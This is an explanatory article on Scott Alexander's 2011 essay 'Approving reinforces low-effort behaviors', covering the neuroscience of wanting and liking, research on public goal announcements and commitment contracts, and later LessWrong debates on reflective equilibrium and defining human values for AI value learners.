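# Wanting, liking and approving: Scott Alexander's "Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors" and its later uses

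## Wanting, liking and the essays that led up to the post

Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, published the short essay "Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors" on 17 July 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He borrowed from neuroscience the distinction between wanting a thing (being motivated to get it) and liking it (enjoying it when it comes). He added a third attitude, approving, which means endorsing a desire or action as fitting one's self-image. Any of the three can occur without the others. He argued that approving of an action makes a person only slightly more likely to repeat it, so approval determines easy actions, but other motives tend to outweigh it when the action is hard.

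The essay is the thirteenth of sixteen in its sequence, as listed on the LessWrong Wiki page *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*. It takes for granted the earlier essays and the rat experiments behind them.

### Berridge's distinction

In the 1980s most researchers who studied reward, including the University of Michigan psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. As Berridge and Robinson recall in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), they meant their 1989 experiment only to add evidence for this view. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains and watched the animals' faces as they tasted sugar. Rats, apes and human infants all respond to sweetness with relaxed, rhythmic movements of the tongue and mouth, and to bitterness with gapes. The researchers expected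 the rats to show fewer signs of pleasure, but they showed the usual number, even though they no longer looked for food or ate it. In a later experiment, electrical stimulation of the dopamine pathway quadrupled rats' motivation to eat without adding to their signs of enjoyment.

Berridge and his colleagues concluded that two processes normally work together but can separate. They call the motivational one "wanting", or incentive salience, which is the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on attention and action. It depends on a large and robust brain system in which dopamine is central. "Liking", or pleasure, comes from a few tiny "hedonic hot spots". The one in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, is about a cubic millimeter in a rat and takes up a tenth of that structure. Opioids and cannabis-like chemicals released there make sweetness more enjoyable, but dopamine does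 not. In people, too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced volunteers' desire for more cocaine or amphetamine but left their ratings of the pleasure unchanged. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, maintain this distinction and the theory of addiction they based on it, which holds that repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system overreact to drug cues whether or not the person still enjoys the drug.

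### The salt experiment

People mostly want what they have enjoyed before, so a skeptic might take "wanting" to be the memory of past pleasure and nothing more. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats could come to want something they had only ever found disgusting. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not Terry.)

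Researchers put twelve rats in a chamber where three metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever always appeared before a squirt of 9 percent salt water, about three times as salty as the sea. Rats will rarely drink anything that salty, so the researchers delivered it into their mouths through a tube. A lever on the opposite wall appeared before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats received both liquids without having to press a lever. After at least fifty pairings, they nibbled at the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

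One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change, so a general rise in excitement is a poor explanation. The researchers delivered the salt water again only after this test, and the rats then showed signs of pleasure at its taste forty times as often as before. Several days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted salt at that strength since the test.

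The order of events carries the argument. The rats went to the lever before they had any chance to learn that salt now tasted good, so their motivation could not have been a record of past enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge express this with a model in which the pull of a cue is

V = (r + log κ) + γV′

Here r is the value the animal has learned for the cue, κ (kappa) is the present state of the brain and body, V′ is the value of what comes next, and γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later events. In the state the rats were in during training, κ equals 1, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. A lack of sodium raises κ. If the learned value is −1 and the logarithm of κ rises to 2, the first term goes from −1 to +1, and repulsion becomes attraction with no new learning. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates had proposed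 in the 1980s that the pull of a cue depends on bodily need in this way.

The result is narrower than the slogan "wanting without liking" suggests. More than 80 percent of the rats made some pleasure-related mouth movements at the lever, before any salt arrived, so anticipatory "liking" rose along with "wanting". The experiment separates present wanting from *past* liking. The role of dopamine is also less certain for salt than for other rewards. In the 2019 rat study *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens and saw no effect on salt appetite. Both results may be right, since appetite for salt and attraction to a lever are different measures, but the evidence for the change in behavior is stronger than the evidence for dopamine's role in it.

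Berridge also distinguishes ordinary wanting from cue-triggered "wanting." Ordinary wanting, written without quotation marks, is a cognitive desire for a goal the person can state. Cue-triggered "wanting" comes in pulses, at the sight or vivid thought of a reward, and needs no stated goal. The two usually agree, but Berridge and Robinson point out that they may conflict in a recovering addict, who sincerely desires to abstain but relapses after encountering a drug cue. Alexander would describe the same person as wanting heroin but not approving of it. Cognitive desire is still different from approval, since someone can carefully plan to buy a drug and think less of himself throughout.

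### From the robot to reinforcement

Alexander had taken up this research by January 2010, in *Are wireheads happy?*, an essay on whether people with electrodes in the brain's reward center would enjoy the experience or merely crave it. In his own life, eating one Pringle made him want another, though they tasted no better. He loved every minute of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter. He used such cases to argue against revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices show what they really value. A man who works overtime to buy an iPhone may enjoy his family more but be more motivated to work. A commenter then asked why a mind should have two forms of motivation at all.

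Alexander answered in the July 2011 sequence, which opens with *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. The robot moves around scanning with a camera and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. An onlooker would conclude that it aims to rid the world of blue, but in front of a gray projector that casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram forever and ignores the projector. With a color-inverting lens, it shoots at yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms but has no control over the program changes nothing, except that the robot may feel ashamed. Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" because it carries out a routine rather than choosing actions to achieve an outcome. He wanted readers to consider how far people resemble it.

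Some of the first commenters thought people did not resemble the robot much. One pointed out that people, unlike the robot, can reflect on what they want, and that one can simply ask them. Another replied with a robot that gives a thoughtful, humane answer to the question and "then goes right back to zapping blue." The exchange already raises the problem that approving would later address, that the sincere answer and the behavior may come from different processes.

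Most of the sequence explains behavior by reinforcement, in which a consequence of a behavior makes that behavior more likely to recur. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, from 9 July 2011, Alexander applied this idea to the commenter's question. He proposed that liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, and wanting is how motivation feels. The two usually go together because people are motivated to repeat what has rewarded them. He then described three ways they separate.

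Reinforcement attaches to a behavior in a particular context, so wanting can change with the surroundings even when liking does not. Moviegoers who have enjoyed popcorn in a theater may crave it there, even when dieting, but feel no such urge at a used-car dealership. Alexander never wanted pizza for breakfast, though he expected that he would like it.

Rewards that arrive irregularly can sustain a behavior that is mostly unpleasant. A beginning golfer plays badly and curses himself at nearly every hole, but he keeps coming back to a game he may not enjoy because once in a while he makes par. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner found such unpredictable reward schedules the most addictive, and slot machines work on the same principle.

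The example of the books depends on discounting, the tendency to give a reward less weight because it is delayed (time discounting) or takes work to get (effort discounting). A reader has to get through several pages of strange names before a good novel gives any pleasure, while a book of one-liners is amusing at once. The reader may know that the novel is better and still choose the jokes. Alexander attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply over the first moments of delay and then levels off. In the usual formula, a reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. Suppose that the jokes are worth 3 at once, the novel is worth 10 after four minutes, and k is 1 per minute. At the moment of choice, the novel is worth 2, so the reader picks the jokes. Half an hour earlier, the novel is worth about 0.29 and the jokes about 0.10,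 so the same reader would plan to read the novel.

Alexander concluded that talk of "preferences" oversimplifies such cases. One commenter found nothing odd in a preference for popcorn that varies with location. That seems right for popcorn, since a person can simply prefer "popcorn at the movies". The reply works less well for the books, because their ranking reverses as the moment approaches, though neither book has changed.

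He also warned readers that formal research did not share his view and treated wanting and liking as two systems of different evolutionary design. The salt experiment, published a year and a half later, supported this warning. If wanting were only the motivation left by past reinforcement, the rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted the salt again, but they did not. Context, irregular rewards and discounting help explain why people fail to pursue what they enjoy, but a second system is still needed.

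### Liking as a first estimate

In a later account, *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), the computational neuroscientist Dayan keeps the two systems and still explains them through learning. Food matters to an animal for its nutrients, but by the time the gut registers them, the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to learn which action led to the benefit. Taste provides an immediate guess at the food's value. Dayan proposes that "liking" is this guess and that "wanting" follows the true value that arrives later.

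The model builds on a standard learning rule. The animal holds an estimate V(s) of the long-run worth of each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it compares what it got with what it expected and corrects V(s) by a fraction of the difference. Dayan adds a term φ (phi) for the hint that taste supplies, so the difference becomes

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

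Sweetness raises φ, and the animal immediately raises its estimate of whatever led to the food. When digestion is complete, φ falls back to zero, subtracting exactly what sweetness added. The reward from nutrients offsets this subtraction, but if no nutrients have arrived, the animal lowers its estimate. Because only changes in φ are added to the reward, φ can speed up learning without altering the values the animal finally settles on. Computer scientists call this technique potential-based shaping.

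Dayan simulated three flavors. A very sweet one with no nutritional value gained value almost immediately and then fell to zero. A nourishing one with no sweetness gained value slowly and ended highest. A flavor whose moderate sweetness matched its nourishment reached its proper value quickly and stayed there. These results are predictions, since as far as Dayan knew no one had run the experiment on animals. He calls the simulation "extremely simplified".

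Dayan and Alexander both explain the split between wanting and liking in terms of learning, but they give liking different roles. For Alexander, liking is what reinforcement feels like. For Dayan, it is a provisional reward that later evidence can cancel, which answers the commenter's question about why a mind would need both. Dayan's model does not cover the golfer or the unread novel, because it leaves out the choice between actions. Neither account covers what people think of their own desires.

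### Owned and disowned desires

That is the subject of "Ego syntonic thoughts and values", which Alexander published on the same day as the essay on approving. Psychologists call a thought or desire ego-syntonic when it fits a person's self-image and ego-dystonic when it conflicts with it. Alexander compares an astronaut with a heroin addict, who both have strong desires and act on them. The astronaut treats her desire as her own, saying that she loves her career and worked hard for it. The addict says that he hates heroin and somehow feels compelled to keep taking it, as if the desire came from outside him.

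To explain the difference, Alexander turned to Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist who had argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers lists "false narratives of intention" among the forms self-deception may take. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that people who believe their own story don't show the cues that give away a conscious liar. Alexander had introduced the theory to LessWrong a few essays earlier, in *Trivers on Self-Deception*, where he summarized it as saying that consciousness is "the public relations agency of the brain". The addict cannot hide from himself or his friends that he takes heroin every day. On this theory, though, if he experiences the desire as an alien compulsion, he can sincerely say that he wants to stay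 clean and support his family, and he will get more sympathy than someone who admits to liking heroin better.

The hypothesis is much more speculative than the rat experiments. Commenters objected that the goals people consciously endorse are often socially acceptable without being selected *for* acceptability, and that members of one society sincerely hold very different moralities, from egoism to Christian duty. Another asked what use guilt could be if the mind had a way to escape it, and Alexander changed his text to say that disowning the desire spares the addict social stigma instead of guilt. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) offer a rival explanation in *Protesting too much*. They fault von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring how deception damages people's moral view of themselves, and propose that self-deceivers are signaling to themselves. On this explanation, the addict disowns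 his craving to keep a tolerable opinion of himself, whether or not anyone is listening. Alexander's argument about approving works with either explanation, because it requires only that people find it rewarding to think well of themselves.

He used these ideas to explain willpower. An addict finds heroin strongly rewarding, but poverty, illness and the loss of friends give him strong reasons to stop. Because a respectable person is supposed to care about these reasons, they feel like his own, while the craving feels foreign. If the reasons to stop win, he feels that he has used willpower; if the craving wins, he feels that he did not have enough. On this view, willpower is what people call the result when the side they identify with wins, rather than a separate force that helps decide it.

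## The July 2011 post: eight combinations and an argument about effort

In "Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors", Alexander gives an example for each of the eight possible combinations of wanting, liking and approving.

| Wanting | Liking | Approving | Alexander's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Romantic love, when it goes well |
| Yes | Yes | No | An addict who enjoys heroin but wishes he weren't addicted |
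| Yes | No | Yes | Disc golf, which Alexander plays every day and approves of as sport and family time, though it leaves him stressed and angry |
| Yes | No | No | A friend's coffee habit, which no longer gives her any pleasure or boost |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reading nonfiction, which he enjoys and admires but can rarely bring himself to do |
| No | Yes | No | Heroin for a non-addict, who finds it repugnant but would probably enjoy it |
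| No | No | Yes | Working in a soup kitchen, which is neither fun nor attractive but is what a good person does |
| No | No | No | Torture |

If the examples are accurate, no attitude can be inferred from the other two. Four rows are enough to show this. Love and heroin addiction differ only in approving, love and nonfiction only in wanting, and love and disc golf only in liking. The other four rows support the stronger claim that every combination occurs.

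Commenters disputed the soup kitchen example most. Alexander had allowed that some people find helping others rewarding in itself. One commenter had heard that such work feels unexpectedly good to people who try it, which would move it to the same row as nonfiction. This commenter suggested replacing it with watching *What the Bleep Do We Know!?* and *Expelled*, two popular but bad documentaries, just to know what they were about. Another enjoyed the camaraderie of volunteering, and someone else had tried charitable work without feeling that pleasure. The disagreement matters little, because one person who approves of the work without wanting or enjoying it is enough to fill the row, and the other comparisons would hold even if the row were empty.

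The table does not show that the brain has three separate systems. A single reinforcement system could produce all three attitudes if it responded separately to the taste of coffee, the prospect of a cup and the thought of being someone who needs one. Berridge and his colleagues changed wanting in the laboratory without changing liking. Alexander has no such experiment for approving and relies on readers to recognize the cases from their own lives.

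"No" also has two meanings in the table. The non-addict merely lacks a desire for heroin, while everyone wants to avoid torture. Similarly, a person may disapprove of a coffee habit or have no opinion of it.

One reader compared approving to what therapists call endorsement, and remembered asking a therapist whether she had read *Twilight*. She admitted, slightly embarrassed, that she had, but said she didn't endorse it. Another reader asked whether the essay drew on *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, a 1988 book by Andrew Ortony and colleagues with a similar trio of desiring, liking and approving. In the book, people desire events, like things and approve of what someone does, whereas Alexander applies all three attitudes to the same activity, so they can conflict.

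### Why approval loses to effort

Alexander observes that when people talk about goals, they are mostly talking about what they approve of. A goal that is hard to achieve is usually something a person approves of but does not want, such as learning Swahili, his example from earlier in the sequence. He explains only briefly why such goals fail. One commenter read the essay twice without finding the title's conclusion in it, and another supplied the missing steps.

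"Approving" in the title means approving of one's own act. Praise from other people is a separate reward and can be a strong one. Thinking well of oneself is pleasant, so approval mildly reinforces an act. Effort works like a punishment, and a strong reward can outweigh the effort of a hard task, but approval alone is too weak. When an act takes almost no effort and has no other important consequences, even weak reinforcement can decide whether someone does it. Alexander's example is someone newly interested in philosophy who moves an arm from side to side to check that the mind really controls the body. Curiosity is enough to make that person move an arm, but it might not be enough to get them through a difficult book.

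The argument amounts to a sum:

N = a + r − e

Here a is the reward from approving of the act, r is the balance of all other rewards and punishments, and e is the effort. The person acts if N is above zero.

Suppose, as an illustration, that Alexander's approval of studying Swahili adds 1 to his motivation and the effort subtracts 5. The total is −4, so he doesn't study. His remedy is to tell all his friends that he will begin learning Swahili today. Saying so takes almost no effort, so approval is enough to make him do it. He will then look stupid if he doesn't study. If avoiding that embarrassment adds 6, the total becomes 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, and he studies. If his friends are forgetful and avoiding embarrassment adds only 3, the total is −1 and he still doesn't study. Alexander concedes that the announcement may not be enough.

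He finds the same method in other familiar tricks. A dieter who buys no sweets at the store has to go back if he wants some later, which raises the effort of eating them. A binge shopper who freezes her credit cards in a block of ice has to wait for it to melt, and the delay makes the reward count for less. A user of stickK, a website for commitment contracts, pledges money that he will lose if he fails, which adds a punishment. *Investigating Rewards and Deposit Contract Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Behavior Change* explains that depositing one's own money brings the risk of loss into the present and so uses people's aversion to losses.

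These acts are easy partly because of when people do them. The dieter in the store still has to resist a craving, but it is probably weaker than it would be at home with an open bag in front of him. Distance from the temptation therefore explains part of what Alexander attributes to the ease of the act.

He extends the argument to goals that nobody else knows about, which people enforce by threatening to think less of themselves: "The mind is using mind's opinion of the mind to blackmail the mind." This is harder to fit into the sum, because if self-approval is a weak reward, the threat of losing it should also be weak and could hardly supply the 6 in the illustration. It might if failure hurt a person's self-image much more than success helped it. Alexander's example is someone who tries to make her goal "a Big Deal" so she will feel extra bad if she fails.

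One commenter asked whether anyone had achieved something substantial through a series of effortless acts. Another had first heard of the programming language Python in 2007 but started learning it only in the past year. This commenter downloaded it one day, installed it a week later while clearing out a folder, and left the tutorial open for days before reading it. When the exercises got hard, the commenter stopped but left the windows open as a reminder.

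### When approval decides

The title mentions only low effort, but the essay also requires that the act be "empty of other reinforcement", and this second condition matters more. Checking a phone takes hardly any effort, and people do it constantly while disapproving of the habit, because the reward is strong. If the effort is close to 0, the reward is 3 and disapproval counts for −1, the total is still 2. Approval decides the outcome when the other factors nearly cancel out, which can also happen with a hard task. A runner whose eagerness and dread almost balance may enter a marathon because she likes to think of herself as someone who runs them.

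Speech is one of Alexander's main examples of an act that approval controls, but the prospect of social reward may also drive it. On the hypothesis he published the same day, people embrace the desires that earn them social credit and disown the ones that lose them sympathy. Someone who announces that he will learn Swahili may be admired immediately, so he may have spoken because he approved of the plan or because he expected his friends to approve of it. A private note would be a cleaner example because his friends wouldn't see it.

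The admiration could also reduce his reason to study, since he already has part of the reward. One commenter warned that telling all their friends about a plan might make people less likely to carry it out. Another thought the effect depended on what they announced. "I will become a writer" would probably do harm, but "I'm going to be writing this evening" might help, because friends who saw the speaker out drinking that night could ask why he wasn't writing.

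### Do announced goals help?

In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues reported four experiments that support the warning. They reasoned that people committed to an identity, such as being a lawyer, collect signs that they have it. An intention that other people have noticed can serve as one, so carrying it out becomes less necessary.

In the first experiment, 49 psychology students at a German university wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them or said the page had been included by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, the students whose intentions she had read reported acting on each one on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 for the others. Because these were the students' own reports, the researchers next measured behavior directly. They asked 32 law students how strongly they intended to make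 the best use of educational opportunities, then let them work on legal cases for up to 45 minutes, plus time to finish the last one. Students whose answer the experimenter had checked worked for an average of 41.5 minutes, compared with 45.7 for those who had dropped their forms in a box.

In the third experiment, 63 psychology students could watch up to 40 minutes of a videotaped therapy session. Among those most committed to becoming clinical psychologists, students whose intention to study such videos had gone unnoticed watched for 39 minutes, while those whose intention had been noticed watched for 28. Being noticed made no difference to students who did not plan on that career. In the last experiment, 24 law students either told a small group their career intentions or rated pictures of landscapes. They then saw five pictures of a German supreme court judge, ranging from small to large,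 and marked on a line below them how much they felt like a jurist. The students who had shared their intentions made their marks nearer the large picture.

All four results are in the same direction, but the samples were small, and the 11-minute difference comes from only 13 people. In the three experiments that measured effort, "going public" meant that an experimenter, not a friend, looked at a form, and no one was going to tease the students for failing. The experiments therefore tested the immediate credit for an announcement without the later embarrassment that Alexander's plan depends on.

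Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that greater accountability or a specific standard that listeners could check might remove the effect. Drawing on a 2008 paper by Koo and Fishbach, they also suggested wording an intention as a commitment to the goal rather than as progress toward it. FORRT's *Dynamics of self-regulation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt for the 2008 paper, and it failed.

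Two later experiments in Susewind and Walkowitz's *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion* (2020) showed a related effect, although neither was a direct replication. In the first, 180 students chose which improvements to their university to endorse. Some ballots offered mostly measures that helped others, and some mostly measures that helped the student. The experimenter read the choices aloud, or the student sealed them in an envelope. Students who had publicly endorsed helping others then gave the researchers less help with another task than those who had done so privately. Students who had publicly endorsed selfish measures gave more help than those who had done so privately. The second experiment repeated the result for helpful choices with a larger sample. Ticking a ballot is the kind of easy, approved act that Alexander had in mind, and here public recognition of it led students to do less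 of the harder task that followed.

Other research supports Alexander, at least when the audience matters to the speaker. *When goals are known* (Klein, Lount and colleagues, 2020) reports four studies in which people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status, because they worried about how that person would judge them. The studies had 890 participants in total, according to Florida Tech's public summary, *Goals & Audience*. In Ohio State's *Share your goals but be careful whom you tell*, Klein advises people to choose someone whose opinion they care about.

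Reporting on progress also differs from announcing a plan. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 138 experiments in which monitoring progress improved results by 0.40 standard deviations, and by substantially more when people also reported publicly. Glessmer (2025), in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, followed the literature from the 2009 experiments and found no clear answer. The mixed results make sense if an announcement has two effects, an immediate reward that weakens effort and a later threat that strengthens it. If so, telling friends about a plan to learn Swahili is more likely to work if they will later ask to hear some.

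### Pledged money

Commitment contracts make the later threat explicit. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank employees approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months, account holders took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

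Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 percent) signed. On average, they put in about 550 pesos (11 dollars), roughly a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers in the control group, 9 to 15 percent of whom had quit. That is a large improvement given how few signed, but 66 percent of those who did sign failed to quit. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK at the time and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

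The trial supports Alexander's claim that an act at one moment can change harder behavior later. It gives less support to the idea that approval controls the first act. Before the offer, 73 percent of this group said they wanted to stop smoking at some point, though only 18 percent wanted to stop right away. Opening the account took only a small deposit and a signature, but it also put money at risk, so approval was not the only reinforcement involved. Convenience also mattered, since 12 percent signed when the bank offered to collect deposits at the client's door, compared with 4 percent when clients had to take them to a branch.

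Goldhaber-Fiebert, Garber and Bhattacharya (2013), in *Nudges Toward Longer Exercise Commitments Lead to More Exercise*, studied stickK users, whom they randomly nudged toward exercise contracts of 8 or 20 weeks. *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts*, which covers more than 4,000 people, reports that the nudge toward longer contracts led people to choose them and to meet their goals more often. This comparison shows that a contract's terms matter, but not how the same people would have done without a contract. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which contracts failed to increase physical activity over four to six months.

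Some websites now let people bet on whether someone will reach a stated goal. That person can trade too, and usually reports the result. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that these markets overestimate how often people succeed.

### Typed commands

At the end of the essay, Alexander applies the argument to a future in which people may be able to reprogram themselves at the push of a button. Pushing it would take no effort, and no one would have been rewarded or punished for it before, so what people changed would depend only on what they approved of. He expects the same of a Singularity, a hypothetical transformation of the world by superhuman technology, in which all-powerful machines carried out people's preferences. He says this would be "an ultimate triumph for the ego-syntonic faction of the brain," because people would presumably state their preferences through some easy channel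 such as typed commands.

The prediction depends on the same condition as the claim about speech. A command is easy to type, but a person may type it out of craving or for immediate pleasure, and a machine that obeyed every command would also make cravings easier to satisfy. Alexander's self-modifying person is at less risk of this than someone with a machine that delivers heroin on request, because changing one's own desires need not bring immediate pleasure.

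People already make many easy choices that do not follow their stated priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyzed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. Features the survey had never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as measures of the seven qualities. Rating an answer takes little effort, but people still seem to have responded to the particular answers they saw. Specific requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

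Results for social media are similar. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 40 percent of the time and preferred the baseline 38 percent. People don't always approve of what they say they want, so neither study tests Alexander's prediction directly, but both make it doubtful that giving people an easy way to act on what they approve of is enough to make them do so.

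A platform's owner also influences what users see. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) designed feeds around the stated values of imaginary users. Their comments suggested that platforms keep ranking posts by engagement because it suits the business, regardless of what users value.

The first readers were more uneasy about which part of the mind would win. One joked that, partway through the last paragraph, his brain had supplied its own ending, in which self-modification must always be quick and easy, with no need for "careful deliberation on consequences", so that "we ego-syntonic things writing this" could defeat the "darn Others" that now control most behavior. The joke rests on a conflict of interest, since the part of the mind that argues about the future is also the part that would gain power. Another commenter had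 the same thought and sided with the approving part. This commenter refused to count the wanting and liking systems as moral agents unless they learned to influence the programming of an artificial general intelligence, but added that the approving system did at least approve of the liking systems being happy.

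## From human values to three reward functions, 2011 to 2018

Alexander largely agreed with the commenter who sided with the approving part of the mind. He had once written of unconscious minds, "who cares what they think?" The economist Robin Hanson and others had replied that a person should seek a fair compromise between conscious and unconscious interests. In another essay in the July 2011 sequence, Alexander answered that the unconscious has only urges and no preferences to negotiate over.

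He supported this with a thought experiment. When he is on a diet and sees a cookie, he feels an urge to eat it. But he would have no urge to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the store into his stomach, and he would happily press a green button that removed the urge. A boy who dreams of being an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the dream. Alexander called the boy's goal a preference because it persists when circumstances change, and he called the urge for a cookie a tendency because it does not.

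Commenters found desires that don't fit this division. An addict who wants heroin will invent new ways to get it, as people do when pursuing a goal. One reader hated procrastinating but avoided trying remedies "out of fear they might actually work." This reader was protecting a disowned desire, as the boy protects his dream.

### Reflective equilibrium

Even judgments that people approve of may conflict. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a later essay in the sequence, Alexander imagines that Bob considers ten years in prison fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. After forgetting this answer, Bob recommends five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1 million. A long enough equation might predict both answers, with terms for the thief's wealth, Bob's last meal and his team's recent results. Alexander won't call this equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified by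 it and have brain surgery to get rid of it. If Bob sees his two answers side by side, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and change them.

Philosophers call the end point of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together. Alexander concluded that a tendency that reaches this state is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get", though it still won't motivate anyone automatically. He treated the desire for consistency as one more tendency, which others can outweigh. If a stranger demands $5 and threatens an unimaginably large harm that he almost certainly cannot inflict, multiplying the harm by its probability may favor paying. Alexander would rather be inconsistent than pay. Some readers preferred to assume that there is a better, consistent rule that nobody has found yet.

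Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, asked about a person who slaps himself whenever he sees red, decides on reflection that he shouldn't, and cannot stop. The slapping is a stable tendency, but it would be odd to call it a preference. Alexander replied only that he had chosen the word "tendency" because it implies an action, whereas "intuition" implies a belief. Alexander's treatment of Bob suggests a better answer, which is that the reflex, however stable, is not in equilibrium with the man's other judgments because he would remove it if he could.

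### Simple or complex values

Wei Dai's post "What's wrong with simplicity of value?" then challenged the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, that human values cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution gave people many separate motives. He also thought that losing a single value could ruin the future, which might then look "dull, flat, pointless, or empty", as the notes in *Rationality Reading Group* summarize his view. Wei Dai pointed out that the evolutionary argument concerns motives, while people's actual values may instead be the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium. In that case, many of their apparent values could be mere behavior that they would discard.

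The answer affects how someone might build a safe AI. If the right values are simple, researchers could try to identify them and program them in directly. If they are complex, an AI would have to work them out. One such proposal, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

One commenter asked whether Wei Dai would discard boredom, or sympathy for other people. Wei Dai thought he might. He sometimes wished he were less easily bored, and he suspected he disliked the idea of an easy future mainly because he wanted to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He thought a person needs a reason to turn a feeling into a preference, but not to leave it out. The commenter concluded that the result of reflection depends heavily on where it starts. Someone who begins by guarding against simplification could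 end up with very different values from someone who begins by relaxing that guard. Wei Dai agreed, and was puzzled that Yudkowsky didn't acknowledge the same problem in his own proposal.

Another commenter argued that simple values would be as unlikely as air molecules gathering in one corner of a room, because few possible value systems are simple and a brain holds a lot of accidental detail. Wei Dai answered that some of the detail is plainly irrelevant, such as the involuntary cursing of some people with Tourette's syndrome. A third participant thought that even utilitarianism, supposedly among the simplest theories, is complicated once someone has to say what counts as a pleasure, whether to maximize the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds.

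Wei Dai's point against the evolutionary argument holds, since complex motives don't prove that the values people would endorse are complex. But it doesn't make simple values likely. People feel drawn to friendship, fairness and variety in their lives, and they also approve of them. The definition of approving doesn't guarantee that people approve of only a few things.

A later commenter used Alexander's three attitudes to defend complexity. They equated values in reflective equilibrium with approving, and argued that a future in which people did only what they approved of would be "dull and puritanical", while one in which they did only what they liked would be "pointlessly hedonistic". They concluded that a good future needs both, but that wanting something without liking or approving of it has no value. They also thought that reflection ranks desires without removing the lower ones. For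 example, they approved of reading funny websites, though less than of writing a novel, and had no reservations about it once a good bit of the novel was done.

The same commenter remembered deciding, on reflection, that the approving part of the mind was "a huge prude" and that it was time to have more fun. Alexander could accept that case, because the commenter approved of having more fun after thinking about it. The two disagree only about pleasures that a person would still reject after careful thought. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* departs further from Alexander's view. It identifies a person's values with whatever produces a feeling of "yumminess and yearning" when imagined, such as a night of dancing or an evening around a fire, and treats goodness as a separate idea that people pick up from one another.

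### Sotala's definition of value

An AI learning human values needs a more exact account of what they are. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offered one without citing Alexander's essay. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with economists' standard tool, the utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that a person always chooses the outcome with the highest number. Economists can infer this function from a person's choices without knowing the reasons behind them, and Sotala thought this made it a poor definition of value.

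One of his examples is Less Is More, a test for young children. A child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and gets the treats on the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Choices also don't distinguish wanting from liking. Sotala thought that what people both want and like should count for more than what they only want. Past choices don't show how to apply a value in new circumstances, either. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. To judge whether this change was reasonable, a person has to know why owners wanted control of their land, which a record of their choices doesn't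 show.

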